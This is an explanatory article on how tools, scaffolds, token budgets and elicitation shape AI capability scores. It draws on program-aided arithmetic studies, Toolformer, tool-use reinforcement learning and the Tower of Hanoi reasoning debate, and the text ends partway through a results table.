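# Measuring an AI System's Own Capability When Tools and Scaffolds Raise Its Score

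## What a capability score measures

AI companies, governments and independent testers run capability evaluations to find out what an AI system can do. A typical evaluation is a set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and its result is a score, such as the percentage of tasks solved. These scores matter because some company policies and laws set a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which extra safeguards or duties apply. Yet one model can get very different scores on the same tasks, depending on the software and computing time testers allow it.

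Suppose a tester asks a language model for the product of 48,273,916 and 70,518,264. The model answers at once, with the first few digits right and the middle ones wrong. The tester then gives it access to Python. The model writes a one-line program, a computer runs it, and the model reports the correct product. Researchers call this division of labour program-aided reasoning. Whether the model counts as able to multiply eight-digit numbers depends on why someone is asking. Someone studying what the network has learned would probably say it cannot, but someone who needs the product would say it can, as would someone worried about what a stranger could do with the model and an ordinary laptop.

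### The terms

The *model* here is the trained network, whose fixed weights turn input text into output text. A *tool* is an outside program, such as Python, that the model can call and that returns its result as text. Testers measure the *bare model* when they give it no tools and only the software needed to pass it the question and read the answer.

Other software has to find the program in the model's output, send it to Python and paste the result into the model's next input. That software is part of the *scaffold*, which sets the model's prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rule. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold into six parts: what the model sees of its surroundings, what goes into its input text, the loop that controls when it acts and stops, the actions it can take, the stored record of its work, and the checks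 on its output. Many papers from 2026 call the scaffold a "harness". Engineers usually call a model in a scaffold an agent, and according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent always means evaluating the model and scaffold together.

If the bare model solves 30% of a set of such multiplications and the model with Python solves 95%, the *uplift* from Python is 65 percentage points. Scores can also rise without tools. A *reasoning model*, trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers, might do the long multiplication line by line and get it right. This takes more *inference compute*, the computation used while a model is answering. Testers usually cap it with a *token budget*, a limit on how many tokens (word pieces) the model may read and write on one task. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting,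 tools, scaffolds or further training.

### Three scores for one model

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, write a score as a function S(m, c, j) of the model, the scaffold and the marking rule. With the marking rule folded into the test and the token budget added, this becomes S(m, c, b, t): the score of model m in scaffold c, with budget b, on test t. A leaderboard typically holds some of these fixed and varies m, and its readers take the result for a property of m alone. At least three different quantities can go by the name of "the model's score":

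- The bare score is S(m, ∅, b, t), where ∅ stands for the least software that will run the test at all.
- The standard-scaffold score is S(m, c₀, b, t), where every model runs in the same scaffold c₀.
- The best score within a budget is the maximum of S(m, c, b, t) over all scaffolds c that stay within b.

Nobody can try all scaffolds, so testers estimate the best score from the few they tried, and the true maximum may be higher. The estimate can also be too high, because a tester who tries twenty scaffolds on the same questions and reports the highest result is partly reporting luck. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore tells evaluators to tune their settings on one part of a test and take the reported score from another. It suggests holding back 20–30%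 of the questions as a starting point.

The budget also has to include the number of attempts. If a model solves a task 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 98% chance of at least one success in three tries, but only a 42% chance of three successes. Testers call the first measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. It suits cases where the user can recognise a correct answer on sight, which most users can't do for an eight-digit product.

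What to measure depends on the purpose. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many public benchmarks, recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and leading commercial products for assessing the frontier of capability. On one coding test, it found that changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 15%. The International Network similarly wants every model graded the same way, but it lets prompts and settings vary when the aim is to learn what a model can do, since evaluators learn little from a prompt that suits the model badly.

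### Why the model has no fixed share of the score

A score cannot always be split into a part due to the model and a part due to the scaffold. The following table illustrates this with invented percentages of arithmetic problems solved by two models. Model A is fairly good at arithmetic and poor at writing code, and Model B is the reverse.

| Invented scores | No tools | With Python | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
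| Model A | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Model B | 20 | 90 | 55 |
| Average | 30 | 70 | 50 |

The main effect of the model is the difference between the row averages, which is 10 points in favour of B. The main effect of the scaffold is the difference between the column averages, which is 40 points in favour of Python. The interaction measures how much the scaffold's effect depends on the model. Python adds 70 points to B and 10 to A, so the interaction is 60 points, larger than either main effect.

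Suppose a company moves from Model A without tools, at 40%, to Model B with Python, at 90%. The share of the 50-point gain due to the new model depends on which change is made first. If the company changes the model first, the score falls by 20 points, and Python then adds 70. If it adds Python first, the score rises by 10 points, and the new model then adds 40. The model's main effect is +10, the average of −20 and +40, but the model doesn't add 10 points in either order. Had B scored 50% without tools and 60% with Python, the interaction would have been zero, and the model would have contributed 10 of the 20 points gained in either order.

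This can affect whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If the threshold were 60%, a test without tools would place both models below it and rank A as more capable. Only B with Python would cross it.

Real leaderboards also lack most combinations of models and scaffolds. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair 500 real software faults. It divided the variance in ability across runs between the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing. Over all runs, the shares were 53%, 38% and 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, which leaves little basis for separating the model's effect from the scaffold's. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped properly, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%, with a wide margin of error (54% to 93% for the model).

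Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on τ-bench, a test of customer-service conversations. Across three models and four scaffolds, the scaffold accounted for more of the variance than the model did, and the models' ranking changed from one scaffold to another. They had only 15 tasks per combination and the differences were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence about scaffolds in general. The range of models probably also explains part of the contrast, because a wider gap between the best and worst models in a sample makes the model's share of the variance look larger. Bulut's runs span almost three years, and their scores range from 0.4% to 79% of tasks solved.

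Adding more test questions does not remove the problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rankings of fixed model–scaffold pairs scored between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the benchmark. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

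σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(interaction) / n),

where σ² is a variance and n is the number of scaffolds tried. If the two variances are equal, one scaffold gives a ceiling of 0.5 and four give 0.8, however many questions the test has. For a buyer choosing a complete system, the interaction is part of what they want to know. For someone ranking models, it is error.

A scaffold's effect also depends on the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzed 60,112 results on whether models behaved safely and found that the interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about 3.2 times as large as the scaffold's average effect. Both were small (the interaction explained 1.5% of the variance), but the finding is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a scaffold will raise scores on one test as much as it did on another.

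### The choices inside a bare test

Even a test without tools (∅) requires choosing settings. The most basic is the output limit. A model limited to twenty tokens has to produce the eight-digit product at once, while one allowed twenty thousand can work it out. The limit can distort results by accident. Epoch AI ran open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, through several hosting companies. One model, gpt-oss 120B, needs more than 32,000 tokens to take the test properly, and some hosts allowed fewer. Other hosts cut answers off below their advertised limits. A cut-off answer usually counts as wrong, even if the model would have gone on to answer correctly.

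Hosts also differ in context length, the most text a model can take in at once, so the International Network advises evaluators to record which host they used. Sampling settings vary too. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely one. Four common testing programs use default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1.0, and they also give the model different instructions. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant on such a short test. The choice of prompt and temperature therefore seems to matter little for a modern reasoning model answering single questions.

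Memory is a harder case. The weights stay fixed during a test, so whatever the model "remembers" from an earlier turn is text that the software resends. Someone has to decide whether to resend the whole conversation, a summary, or the conversation without the model's private working. If the model writes out the partial products in one turn and the software drops them before the next, the model can't add them up, and it is unclear whether that failure reflects the model's own capability. A bare score is best understood as a score in a very thin scaffold, and testers can disagree about how thin that scaffold should be.

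### Who makes the decisions

So far a scaffold has been something that testers either add or leave out. Zhang and colleagues instead ask which decisions the scaffold takes over from the model. Their test, ComtradeBench, has an agent download trade records page by page from a mock data service. The service returns errors, duplicate records and misleading rows of totals, and the agent has to submit a clean set. The model has the same three tools throughout. What changes is the division of labour, at three levels:

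- At L0 the scaffold makes every critical decision. It retries after errors, fetches all the pages, removes duplicates and totals, and submits the result. The model only fills in blanks in a template.
- At L1 the scaffold fetches the pages and writes the final file, and the model decides only whether to retry or skip after an error.
- At L2 the model does all of it, including writing out the cleaned records and submitting them.

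In the multiplication example, an L0 scaffold would pick out the two numbers and multiply them itself, so almost any model would get full marks. At L2, the model would have to decide to use Python, write the program and report the result.

On a task built around duplicate records, seven models submitted byte-identical files at L0. At L2, four got everything right, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and two scored zero, so the L0 score measured the scaffold. The original marking rule checked the form of a submission and gave invented records the same 0.987 as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues had to change both the scaffold and the marking to show the differences between models properly.

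L2 is not a pure measure of the model either. In a wider set of tasks, Llama-3.3-70B retrieved about 83% of the records at L1 but scored zero at L2 because it submitted empty files instead of writing the records out. Another task required 750 rows, more than any model could submit at once, so its L2 score reflected output limits and the researchers excluded it. L1 was uninformative because no model chose to skip in 120 runs.

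Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that a score supports a claim about a model only if the model makes all the decisions that the claim is about. Otherwise, testers should either let the model make those decisions or describe the score as the performance of a system. The rule is sensible, but testers can apply it only after deciding what they are claiming. For example, the claims that a model "can multiply" and that it "can get a product by any available means" require different tests.

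### Where the agent ends

Reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward, separates an agent from its environment. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, count as environment anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge", so even a robot's motors usually fall outside it. By this rule a Python interpreter is environment, because the model chooses the program but doesn't control what Python returns for it. In the opening example, then, the model can write a correct multiplication program, and Python does the multiplying. But Sutton and Barto also let the boundary depend on the purpose. A driver's actions could be muscle twitches, turns of the wheel or choices of destination. Similarly, a company selling a model with Python built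 in could reasonably treat the pair as one agent. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that researchers can count a step that processes the input as part of either the agent or the environment. That choice changes basic quantities such as the value function, which gives the reward an agent can expect from a given situation. A capability threshold also depends on the boundary, so whoever writes one has to state where the agent ends.

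## Arithmetic word problems solved by running code

In November 2022, two research groups published almost the same method for getting language models to do arithmetic, in which the model writes a short program and Python runs it. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) called the combination a program-aided language model. It compared this method with *chain of thought*, in which the prompt contains a few problems with solutions worked out in words, and the model answers a new problem in the same style.

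Their main test was GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school math problems written by people. *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, who get 6 each. Such problems were hard for the models of the time. GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved 15.6% when it answered directly and 46.9% with chain of thought.

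### The bakery problem

In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a bakery bakes 200 loaves and sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon. A grocery store then returns 6 unsold loaves, and the task is to find how many loaves the bakery has left. With chain of thought, the model added up the sales to get 132, calculated 200 − 132 − 6, and answered 62 instead of the correct 74.

With PAL, the prompt contains solved problems written as lines of Python, without their final answers. The model continues the pattern by writing a program for the new problem. Python runs the program once, after the model has finished, and its output is the answer. A correct program for the bakery would look like this:

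```
loaves_baked = 200
loaves_sold = 93 + 39
loaves_returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - loaves_sold + loaves_returned
```

This is a slightly odd example for the method because the chain of thought contains no arithmetic error. The model correctly calculated 200 − 132 − 6 = 62, but it was wrong to subtract the returned loaves. Python would have computed 62 from the same plan, so if PAL gets this problem right, it is because writing code led the model to a better plan. PAL can therefore raise a score by improving either the plan or the calculation, and the score alone doesn't show which.

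In the other November paper, *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) also give the model SymPy, a Python library that solves equations. They point out that chain of thought handles repetition badly. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of completing 50 additions without an error. A program can do all 50 with a loop of a few lines.

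### Small numbers and large numbers

About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so it hardly tests calculation. Gao and colleagues therefore made a second version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. They ran both tests on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code:

| Codex, % solved | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.7 | 5.0 |
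| Chain of thought | 65.6 | 23.1 |
| PAL | 72.0 | 61.2 |
| Uplift of PAL over chain of thought | 6.4 | 38.1 |

These figures come from the paper's main table of results. Its text gives 20.1% and 61.5% for the last two GSM-Hard scores.

The same tool gave the same model six times as much uplift when the problems contained larger numbers. Uplift also depends on the baseline. On GSM8K, it would be 52 points instead of 6 if measured against direct answers.

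Large numbers could have hurt chain of thought by causing arithmetic errors or by confusing the model about what to calculate. Gao and colleagues compared the model's reasoning on the original and large-number versions of 25 questions. In 16 of them the reasoning was nearly identical, which suggests that calculation was the main problem. One question, for example, asks how many cars in a bumper-car rink are yellow. The large-number version gives the rink 9,318,738 red cars but only 75 cars in total, which is impossible. The model still set up the right subtraction, but answered −55,828,829 instead of −46,593,607.

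The check was small, and the paper does not say whether all 25 answers were wrong. Planning also failed at least once, on a question that gives a $2 discount on each of three baskets of food. With small numbers the model correctly subtracted 3 × 2 dollars, but with large ones it subtracted 18 × 2, using the price of a basket in place of the number of baskets. Still, unfamiliarity with large numbers doesn't seem to explain the errors, since putting large numbers in the prompt's worked examples raised the chain-of-thought score only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

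The answer key for GSM-Hard is a possible source of bias. For the 71% of problems that PAL had already solved, Gao and colleagues put the new number into PAL's own program and took its output as correct. For the rest, they sampled more programs and worked out the last 50 answers by hand. This probably favours PAL a little, because a flawed program can give the right answer for small numbers by accident. But they inspected 25 of the programs and found no errors, so this bias is unlikely to explain much of a 38-point difference.

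### When more attempts can replace the tool

Gao and colleagues also had Codex answer each GSM8K question 40 times and took the most common answer. This raised the chain-of-thought score to 78.0% and the PAL score to 80.4%, cutting the gap from 6.4 points to 2.4. Voting over 40 chains of thought also did better than using a single PAL program. On this test, extra inference compute could replace most of what Python added, but it required generating about forty times as much text.

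Extra attempts barely narrow the gap between chain of thought and programs when the calculations are harder. Chen and colleagues tested Codex on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports whose numbers often run into the millions. Codex scored 40.4% with a single chain of thought and 64.5% with a single program. With 40 attempts each, the scores were 44.4% and 68.1%, so the gap stayed at about 24 points, even though the marking allowed chain of thought a small rounding error. On GSM8K, the team's gap shrank from 8.5 points to 2.0, much as Gao and colleagues had found.

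The difference makes sense because voting picks the correct answer if that answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. Voting will help a model that usually adds 93 and 39 correctly. If a model almost never gets a seven-digit multiplication right, it will produce 40 different wrong answers, and voting won't help.

### What Python does and what the model does

Gao and colleagues then removed the interpreter, so Codex still wrote a program but had to state the program's output itself. It solved 23.2% of GSM8K problems this way, compared with 72.0% when Python ran the code and 19.7% when it answered directly. They concluded that most of PAL's benefit comes from the interpreter, not the style of the prompt.

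I would be wrong to read 23.2% as the best the model could do without Python, however, since chain of thought reached 65.6%.

A likely reason is that a chain of thought includes each intermediate result, while a program contains only variable names and operations, so the model had to produce the final number in one step.

An interpreter helps little if the program is badly written. When the prompt's examples wrote each solution as a one-line formula, the score fell to 47.8%, well below chain of thought. Replacing names such as `money_left` with single letters lowered the score from 71.8% to 59.0%. Variable names don't affect how Python runs a program, so the meaningful names must have been helping the model to plan. Chen and colleagues found similar losses from both changes.

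Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler tool, a calculator that corrects the arithmetic in a finished chain of thought, but it raised Codex's GSM8K score by only 2.3 points. A full interpreter may have helped more partly because writing code helps the model plan, but they attribute the difference mainly to the calculator's rigid software, which missed many of the calculations.

When Python does the calculating, the remaining errors are mostly the model's own mistakes in reading or reasoning. Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on numerical questions about financial tables and text. In 47% the model had picked out a wrong value, in 33% it had used the wrong logic, and in 15% it had done both. The other 5% looked correct. A score with Python can therefore be a better measure of how well a model reads and plans than a score without it.

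### How the gain depends on the model

Gao and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with three successive OpenAI models that had trained mainly on ordinary language:

| % of GSM8K solved | Chain of thought | PAL | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 26.5 | 8.6 | −17.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 46.9 | 65.8 | +18.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 65.3 | 69.8 | +4.5 |

The first model wrote code so badly that using PAL cut its score by two thirds. The second gained the most, and the third gained less because it already scored higher without Python. By 2023 there was little room for improvement. Chen and colleagues measured GPT-4 at 92.0% with chain of thought and 97.2% with programs.

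A tester would judge progress quite differently from the two columns. Each new model scored about 20 points higher than the last without Python, while the scores with Python rose by 57 points and then by 4. If a capability threshold were set at 60%, the second model would cross it with Python, but only the third would cross it without Python.

### Training a model to call tools

PAL and Program of Thoughts prompt the model to write code without changing its weights. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead trained a model to decide when to use a tool. It started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a question-answering system, a translator and a Wikipedia search engine.

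The model produced most of its own training data. Given a few examples of calls to each tool, it went through ordinary web text and suggested places to insert more. In a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, a useful call would divide 400 by 1,400 just before the percentage. Software ran each call and then checked whether the result made the following words easier to predict. It kept a call only if

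L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the following text when it sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the error without that result, either with no call at all or with the call alone, whichever is lower. The threshold τ sets how much a call has to help. Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls in place. The finished model receives the result of a call before it goes on writing.

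They tested Toolformer on three sets of arithmetic word problems, without giving any model worked examples:

| % solved | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6.7 billion parameters) | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Toolformer, tools switched off | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Toolformer | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 14.0 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

A small model with a calculator beat one about 25 times its size on all three benchmarks. But the conditions were unfavorable to GPT-3, because Schick and colleagues used its original version, which had no training in following instructions. Chen and colleagues list a later GPT-3 model at 65.7% on SVAMP, more than twice Toolformer's score, when it saw a few examples and answered directly. A calculator can make up for a lack of size, but this comparison is weak evidence of how much arithmetic the larger model could do with better elicitation.

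Learning to use a calculator roughly doubled GPT-J's score on ASDiv even with tools switched off, an effect that PAL could not show. Training on the same text without the calls brought the score only to 9.6%. Schick and colleagues suggest that the model learned some arithmetic from seeing many calls with their results. After such training, the "bare" score could mean at least two things, the original model's score or the trained model's score without its tools.

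The scaffold also partly controlled when the model called a tool. It allowed one call per question and started a call whenever the marker for one was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. On a test of factual knowledge, this threshold raised the share of questions with a call from 40% to 98%. By the rule that Zhang and colleagues propose, Toolformer's scores support claims about the whole system better than claims about the model's judgement of when it needs help. Model size also mattered. In a series of smaller models, most tools began to help only at around 775 million parameters.

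### Learning from reward

By 2025 researchers were using reinforcement learning to train models to use Python. The model runs code while attempting a problem and receives a reward if its final answer is correct, so it can learn for itself when code is worth writing. *ReTool* (2025) reports that on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, this method led to higher accuracy in fewer training steps than training on text alone. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), a model trained with code scored 42.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 18.8% and 31.3% for two models trained with text only. Other teams trained the text-only models, so other differences in training may account for part of the gap.

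Training can matter as much as access to the tool. In *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a range of reasoning and planning tasks from 44.1% to 72.4%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 58.6% with text alone and 70.9% with its own code interpreter. Standard reinforcement learning over all 144 kinds of task brought only marginal improvements, so the team had to train in stages. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped smaller models most. Tool use can also save inference compute, as one of that paper's training methods cut the number of tokens by 30–50% at a similar level of performance.

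A model with a calculator must still choose which calculation to run. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) sorted a model's errors on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Calculation errors were common with both three and four numbers, but planning errors were much more common with four. Training a model to use a tool can also make its planning worse. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) taught a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to call an exact arithmetic system during conversations. Its score on 1,069 fresh GSM8K problems fell from 54.9% to 49.1%. It did worse both when it called the system and when it answered directly, so the training probably damaged its multi-step reasoning.

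### Arithmetic without tools in 2026

Current models can do far more arithmetic without Python than Codex could, provided they can write out their working. In October 2026 Mohsenvand gave ten language models 220 problems, with up to 32,768 tokens for each answer. The problems were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right, so the eight-digit multiplication that opened this subject is now well within their ability. Their only errors were on sums of 300-digit or 1,000-digit numbers.

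The five best open-weight models each solved between 149 and 199 problems, and most of their failures came from running out of tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol finished well within its token budget on the three problems it got wrong. Its wrong sums looked just like its correct ones, so a user without a calculator would have had no warning.

Language models multiply long numbers much less accurately without written working. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested GPT-5 on multiplications with up to 15 significant digits. It got 97.8% exactly right at its highest reasoning setting, using about 8,700 tokens per problem, and 14.2% at its lowest, using 21. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models correctly multiply three-digit numbers more than 90% of the time without written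 working, but even frontier models can't multiply five-digit numbers this way.

Outsiders cannot be certain that the models earned these scores without tools. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators, and the visible reasoning was consistent with that instruction. But the researchers could not see what the companies' software did, so they treat the scores of commercial models as upper bounds.

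A model with a tool can still get arithmetic wrong. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2025 and earlier to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Every model without code execution became much less accurate as the numbers grew. Most errors by the leading models came from misaligning digits or carrying incorrectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did much better, but it sometimes failed to call Python or miscopied the result. Those errors are the model's, even though the test measures the model and tool together.

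Mohsenvand's own system is harder to classify. It solved all 220 problems using Qwen3.5-0.8B, which solved at most 23 by itself. The scaffold lays out each problem as a child would on paper, shows the model three cells at a time and writes down the digits it returns, but never calculates a digit of the result. After extra training, the model gave the right output for all 2,446 views it could be shown, which guarantees a correct answer at any length as long as the scaffold works. A rule that counted only outside tools such as calculators as help would credit the arithmetic to the model, although the model depends on the scaffold to keep track of its place in the calculation.

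## Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles with and without an interpreter

Some classic puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, take many small steps to solve, none of them hard. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used such puzzles to test how far reasoning models could get without tools. They found that accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, and took this as a sign of basic limits on the models' reasoning. Critics replied that the models had lacked tools, or enough room to write the answer.

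The researchers could make each of their four puzzles harder by adding pieces:

- Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping has a row of red checkers, an empty space and a row of blue checkers. The two colors have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards.
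- River Crossing has pairs of actors and agents who share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World asks for a new arrangement of some stacked blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

A simulator checked every move. Any legal solution counted, even a long one, but a single illegal move made the answer wrong. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and ordinary model V3. They could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the team analyzed 25 answers at each puzzle size.

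On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. On River Crossing, they mostly failed with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles but not on small ones, and both failed on large ones. As puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Sceptics welcomed the paper. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented it as further evidence that such models can't reason reliably beyond what they saw in training. The version that Shojaee and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, still describes a "complete accuracy collapse".

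### How long the answers are

To move *n* disks, a player first moves the top *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, then moves the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. At about ten tokens per move, the answers take this much space:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
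|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 |

A program that prints the moves stays the same length however many disks there are:

```
def move(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print(n, start, goal)
        move(n - 1, spare, start, goal)

move(20, 0, 1, 2)
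```

The estimate of ten tokens per move comes from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen credits largely to Anthropic's model Claude Opus. At that rate, no model could write out the solution for 13 disks within a limit of 64,000 tokens. Apple's original test went up to 20 disks, and the researchers later removed all sizes above 12.

Output limits can't explain a collapse at 8 disks, however, because that answer needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped early by choice. In someone else's replication, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that the models usually made a wrong move long before the end. With 8 disks, the first error came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. Stopping early to save space would explain an unfinished answer, but not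 an illegal move.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output limit directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still ran into trouble at around 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at only 4 disks, often making legal moves that just shifted disks back and forth. Changing the scaffold to split up the answer didn't overcome the model's difficulty here.

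### Small errors in long answers

A more likely explanation is that errors accumulate over many moves, as they do in a long series of additions. If a model gets each move right with probability *p* and errors are independent, its chance of solving an *n*-disk puzzle is p^(2ⁿ − 1). DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles, which implies 99.3% accuracy per move under this assumption. At that accuracy, it would solve 43% of 7-disk puzzles and 3% of 9-disk puzzles, so the score can collapse within two disks even if the model is equally reliable on every move.

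The evidence doesn't entirely fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. At a constant rate, the first error should come at about the same point in both. Random token sampling doesn't seem to explain the errors either, since R1 did slightly worse at temperature zero.

Solution length also can't explain the differences between puzzles. The models could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi, but often failed by the fourth move of River Crossing. Lawsen points out that Tower of Hanoi is long but simple. A player can solve it by moving the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only other legal move in between. River Crossing offers more choices at each step, and Shojaee and colleagues think the models had also seen fewer examples of it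 in training. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that what a model can learn depends jointly on how local the effects of a move are, how many moves are available, and how fast the solution grows.

### A puzzle with no solution

Lawsen also found a plain mistake in Apple's test. The researchers used a boat with three places for every River Crossing puzzle with more than three pairs. But *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) gives the smallest workable boat as two places for up to three pairs, three for four or five pairs, and four for six or more. The models therefore scored zero on some puzzles that nobody could solve.

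Shojaee and colleagues responded by keeping only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They argue that their main finding stands because the models were already failing at three pairs. They didn't switch to a larger boat because that changes the nature of the puzzle. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, so nobody is separated from their partner. Repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 trips. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved this version reliably. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. This is another reason to doubt that the number of moves makes a puzzle hard.

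### Letting the model write a program

Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise estimate. This test changed the scoring as well as the format, because a program now counted as an answer. It shows that the models could state the procedure, but not whether they could carry it out.

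In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), all Pfizer employees, gave models a working Python interpreter. They argue that Apple had found an "agentic gap", in which the models could reason but had no means of acting on their plans. Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed at River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat, and sometimes declared the puzzle impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and the non-reasoning model GPT-4o solved it, typically by writing a program that searched the possible positions.

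Khan and colleagues gave both models 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o rejected a full search as too slow, wrote a program based on a faulty shortcut and submitted an invalid solution. The first plan from o4-mini was also faulty, but the model tested it in Python, found that it failed and switched to a method that kept the pairs together. The interpreter was therefore useful for checking a plan as well as carrying it out, but only o4-mini successfully used it to check. These were individual conversations, so they show that such outcomes are possible but are weaker evidence of how often they occur.

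Khan and colleagues also claim that the output limit made failure inevitable at about 13 disks and that this matches Apple's results. The 13-disk figure is about right, but the models Apple tested failed several disks earlier. Khan and colleagues sensibly propose testing reasoning models both without tools and with a standard set of tools that includes an interpreter and a memory.

### Four models under four conditions

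The most systematic comparison came in July 2025. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1, along with the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used Apple's four puzzles at sizes 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, with five runs at each size, under these conditions:

- **No tool:** the model writes out the moves.
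- **Own code:** the model writes code-like instructions and then works through them itself.
- **Scratchpad:** the model writes its answer in up to five parts and leaves itself notes between them.
- **Python:** the model writes a program and Python runs it, as in Program of Thoughts.

The following table adds up the successful runs over all six sizes for the two puzzles with the clearest results.

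| Runs solved, out of 30 | No tool | Own code | Scratchpad | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 30 |
| Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 30 |
| Hanoi, Qwen 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
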